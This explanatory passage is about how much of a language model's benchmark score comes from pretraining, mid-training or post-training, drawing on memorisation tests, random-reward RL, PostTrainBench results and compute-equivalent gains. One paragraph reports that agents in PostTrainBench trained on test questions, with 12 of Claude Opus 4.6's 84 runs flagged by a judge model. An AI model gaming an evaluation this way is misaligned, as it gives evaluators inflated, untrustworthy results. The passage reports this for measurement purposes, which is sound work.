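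Some models may have memorised benchmark answers during pretraining. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released in 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%, close to Llama's. Qwen's pretraining data most likely included many of the MATH-500 problems.

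The chat format accounts for another part of the apparent gain. Qwen's base model scored much lower with the chat format than without it, and much of the improvement from RL only made up that difference.

Wu and colleagues then ran RL on calculations generated after Qwen's release. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. These problems also differed from MATH-500 in other ways, such as requiring long decimals, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of memorisation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the model's internal mechanisms and found that RL can activate memorised data in place of reasoning, which supports the same explanation.

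### Mid-training

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards can also help on newly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied RL to checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on generated school-style arithmetic. Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, even correct rewards added only 0.4 points on average. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, the model scored only 2.5% before RL, but correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. After a further 5 billion tokens of mid-training, it scored 13.5% before RL, and random rewards added 26.8 points.

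That short stretch of mid-training raised the score by 11 points when measured before RL and by 33.5 points when measured after RL with random rewards. In terms of the crossed experiment, the interaction is the difference of 22.5 points, about twice the gain before RL. The mid-training used only 5 billion tokens, little more than a thousandth of the pretraining data.

Results varied widely around the average. Four of the eight runs with random rewards reached 59% to 77.5%, while the others gained little or got worse. Among the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Training with random rewards is therefore unreliable, but it can reveal differences that don't show up in a benchmark score.

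Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on identical saved answers with identical random rewards, so that the later checkpoint could not gain more just because it wrote better answers for RL to reinforce. With answers from the end of pretraining, the average gain was 0.6 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. With answers from mid-training, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Mid-training had therefore changed how the model responded to training as well as what it wrote.

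In another experiment, the researchers replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. The best run's score still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model could not have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so RL must have made it better at using abilities it already had.

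This makes the boundary between pretraining and post-training partly a matter of definition. Suppose a model scores 10% before mid-training, 35% after it and 70% when finished. Post-training added 60 points if mid-training counts as part of it and 35 if it doesn't. Developers who put instructions and worked solutions into mid-training will seem to get less from post-training than those who save the same data for SFT. A crossed experiment can treat mid-training as a third factor, which raises the number of combinations from four to eight if each stage has two versions.

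### Different post-training on the same base model

Two finished models built on the same base model differ only in their post-training, so comparing them shows its effect. This is easy when a developer names the base model, as DeepSeek did for V3 and R1. For closed models, outsiders have to guess which base model was used. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* uses two clues. Models with different knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which they know little about the world, probably have different base models. Models with similar prices are probably similar in size.

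From these clues, the project guessed that OpenAI built o1 and the version of o3 it announced in December 2024 on GPT-4o, but built the version of o3 it released in April 2025 on GPT-4.1. The nearly equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 aren't enough to confirm or rule this out, because different base models can have almost the same loss. The project also thought that OpenAI would probably make GPT-5 by adding reasoning training to GPT-4.5 or to a new base model of similar size. The losses OpenAI has since published make GPT-4.5 an unlikely base for GPT-5, because no later model matched GPT-4.5's loss until GPT-5.5.

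Even if the guess is correct, comparing GPT-4o with o1 doesn't give the full effect of post-training. GPT-4o was instruction-tuned before its release, so the gap between the two models measures the difference between two kinds of post-training.

PostTrainBench fixes the base models openly and varies who post-trains them. An AI agent receives one of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and one of seven benchmarks. It has ten hours on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip, and may choose its own data and methods, but it may not train on test questions or substitute another model. In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a weighted average of 23.2%, less than half that of the developers' own finished versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B-Base:

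| Post-training | Average | GSM8K | BFCL | ArenaHard (creative writing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, working as an agent | 36.5 | 75.0 | 93.5 | 13.6 |
| Qwen's own | 44.8 | 82.2 | 84.0 | 49.2 |

The base model is the same throughout this table, so all the differences come from post-training and the format it teaches. The agent closed 79% of the gap between the base model and Qwen's finished version, but very unevenly. It did better than Qwen's developers at function calling, where a program can check the answers, but stayed far behind in creative writing.

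The comparison favors the agent in one respect, because the agent trains a separate model for each benchmark, while Qwen's developers made one general-purpose model. The agent can also cheat by training on test questions. Rank and colleagues used a judge model to check the training data for this, and it flagged 12 of Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs. They gave these runs the base model's score, but any contamination that the judge missed would count as skill at post-training.

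### Gains expressed as compute

Points on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so in 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to raise the score as much as the improvement did. If scores rise by $b$ points for each tenfold increase in compute, an improvement of $\Delta$ points has a compute-equivalent gain of

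$$10^{\Delta/b}$$

An improvement of 6 points corresponds to a factor of 5.6 if $b$ is 8, but to a factor of 1,000 near the top of a benchmark, where $b$ might be only 2. The factor therefore depends on where on the curve the researcher measures it, and large factors often involve extrapolating far beyond any existing model.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP of pretraining. After fine-tuning on 64,000 task examples, they did so at about $5.6\times10^{20}$ FLOP. A small amount of fine-tuning therefore reduced the pretraining compute needed to beat guessing on this benchmark by a factor of about 23. Much of that reduction probably reflects practice at multiple-choice questions, since the lead of newer models on MMLU came mostly from its format.

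*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the score that post-training can reach from a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses results from about 7,000 models, most of them post-trained by many different people. An average would mix good recipes with bad ones, so the researchers estimate the score that only 2% of models at each level of compute exceed. They fit an S-shaped curve using a penalty that penalizes a model one point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model one point below it, which pushes the curve up until about 98% of the models lie beneath it.

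At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the estimated limits are:

| Benchmark | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems) | 54% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA | 42% |

Base models already come close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but fall far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Post-training therefore seems to add little to exam knowledge and a great deal to mathematics and instruction following, as the results for individual models also suggested.

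The researchers tested the curves by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, the limit kept rising. In a separate fit for models with 13 billion parameters, it rises from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training such a model on 13 trillion tokens takes about $10^{24}$ FLOP, so the 54% in the table, which pools models from different dates, is already out of date for mathematics.

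A rising limit doesn't show which stage improved. Better pretraining data, mid-training on mathematics, better RL and leaked test problems would all raise it at the same compute. The researchers checked for leaks by asking whether models released after AIME 2025 did better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted. Among 90 models, the difference was positive but could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The check also can't detect leaks of MATH-500, which would raise the predicted scores and could hide a leak of AIME.

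### A protocol for a developer

A developer with all the checkpoints can measure both effects directly:

1. Save the model before and after mid-training, and measure bits per byte at both points on several kinds of text newer than the training data.
2. Test both checkpoints with few-shot prompts, without the chat format, and estimate pass@k from at least a few hundred answers per problem. Use newly written or generated problems.
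3. Apply at least two recipes to at least two base models. Tune the learning rate for each pair and repeat every run.
4. Include a run with random rewards, to see how much of RL's gain needs correct ones.
5. Report the base effect under each recipe and the recipe effect on each base, so that readers can see the interaction.

### A protocol for an outsider

Someone who has only the finished model can seldom divide its score between the stages, but can narrow the possibilities:

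1. Look for an earlier release with the same base model, using the developer's statements first and then knowledge cutoffs and prices. State how certain the match is.
2. Compare the two releases with the same tools and, as far as possible, the same limit on thinking.
3. Use problems published after both models' knowledge cutoffs. On older benchmarks, give the models truncated problems and see whether they can complete them.
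4. If no release shares the base, compare the score with open-weight models of similar pretraining compute, when a credible estimate of that compute exists. A higher score could then come from better data, mid-training or post-training.
5. Give a range for each stage's contribution, or only the total improvement if the base model is unknown.
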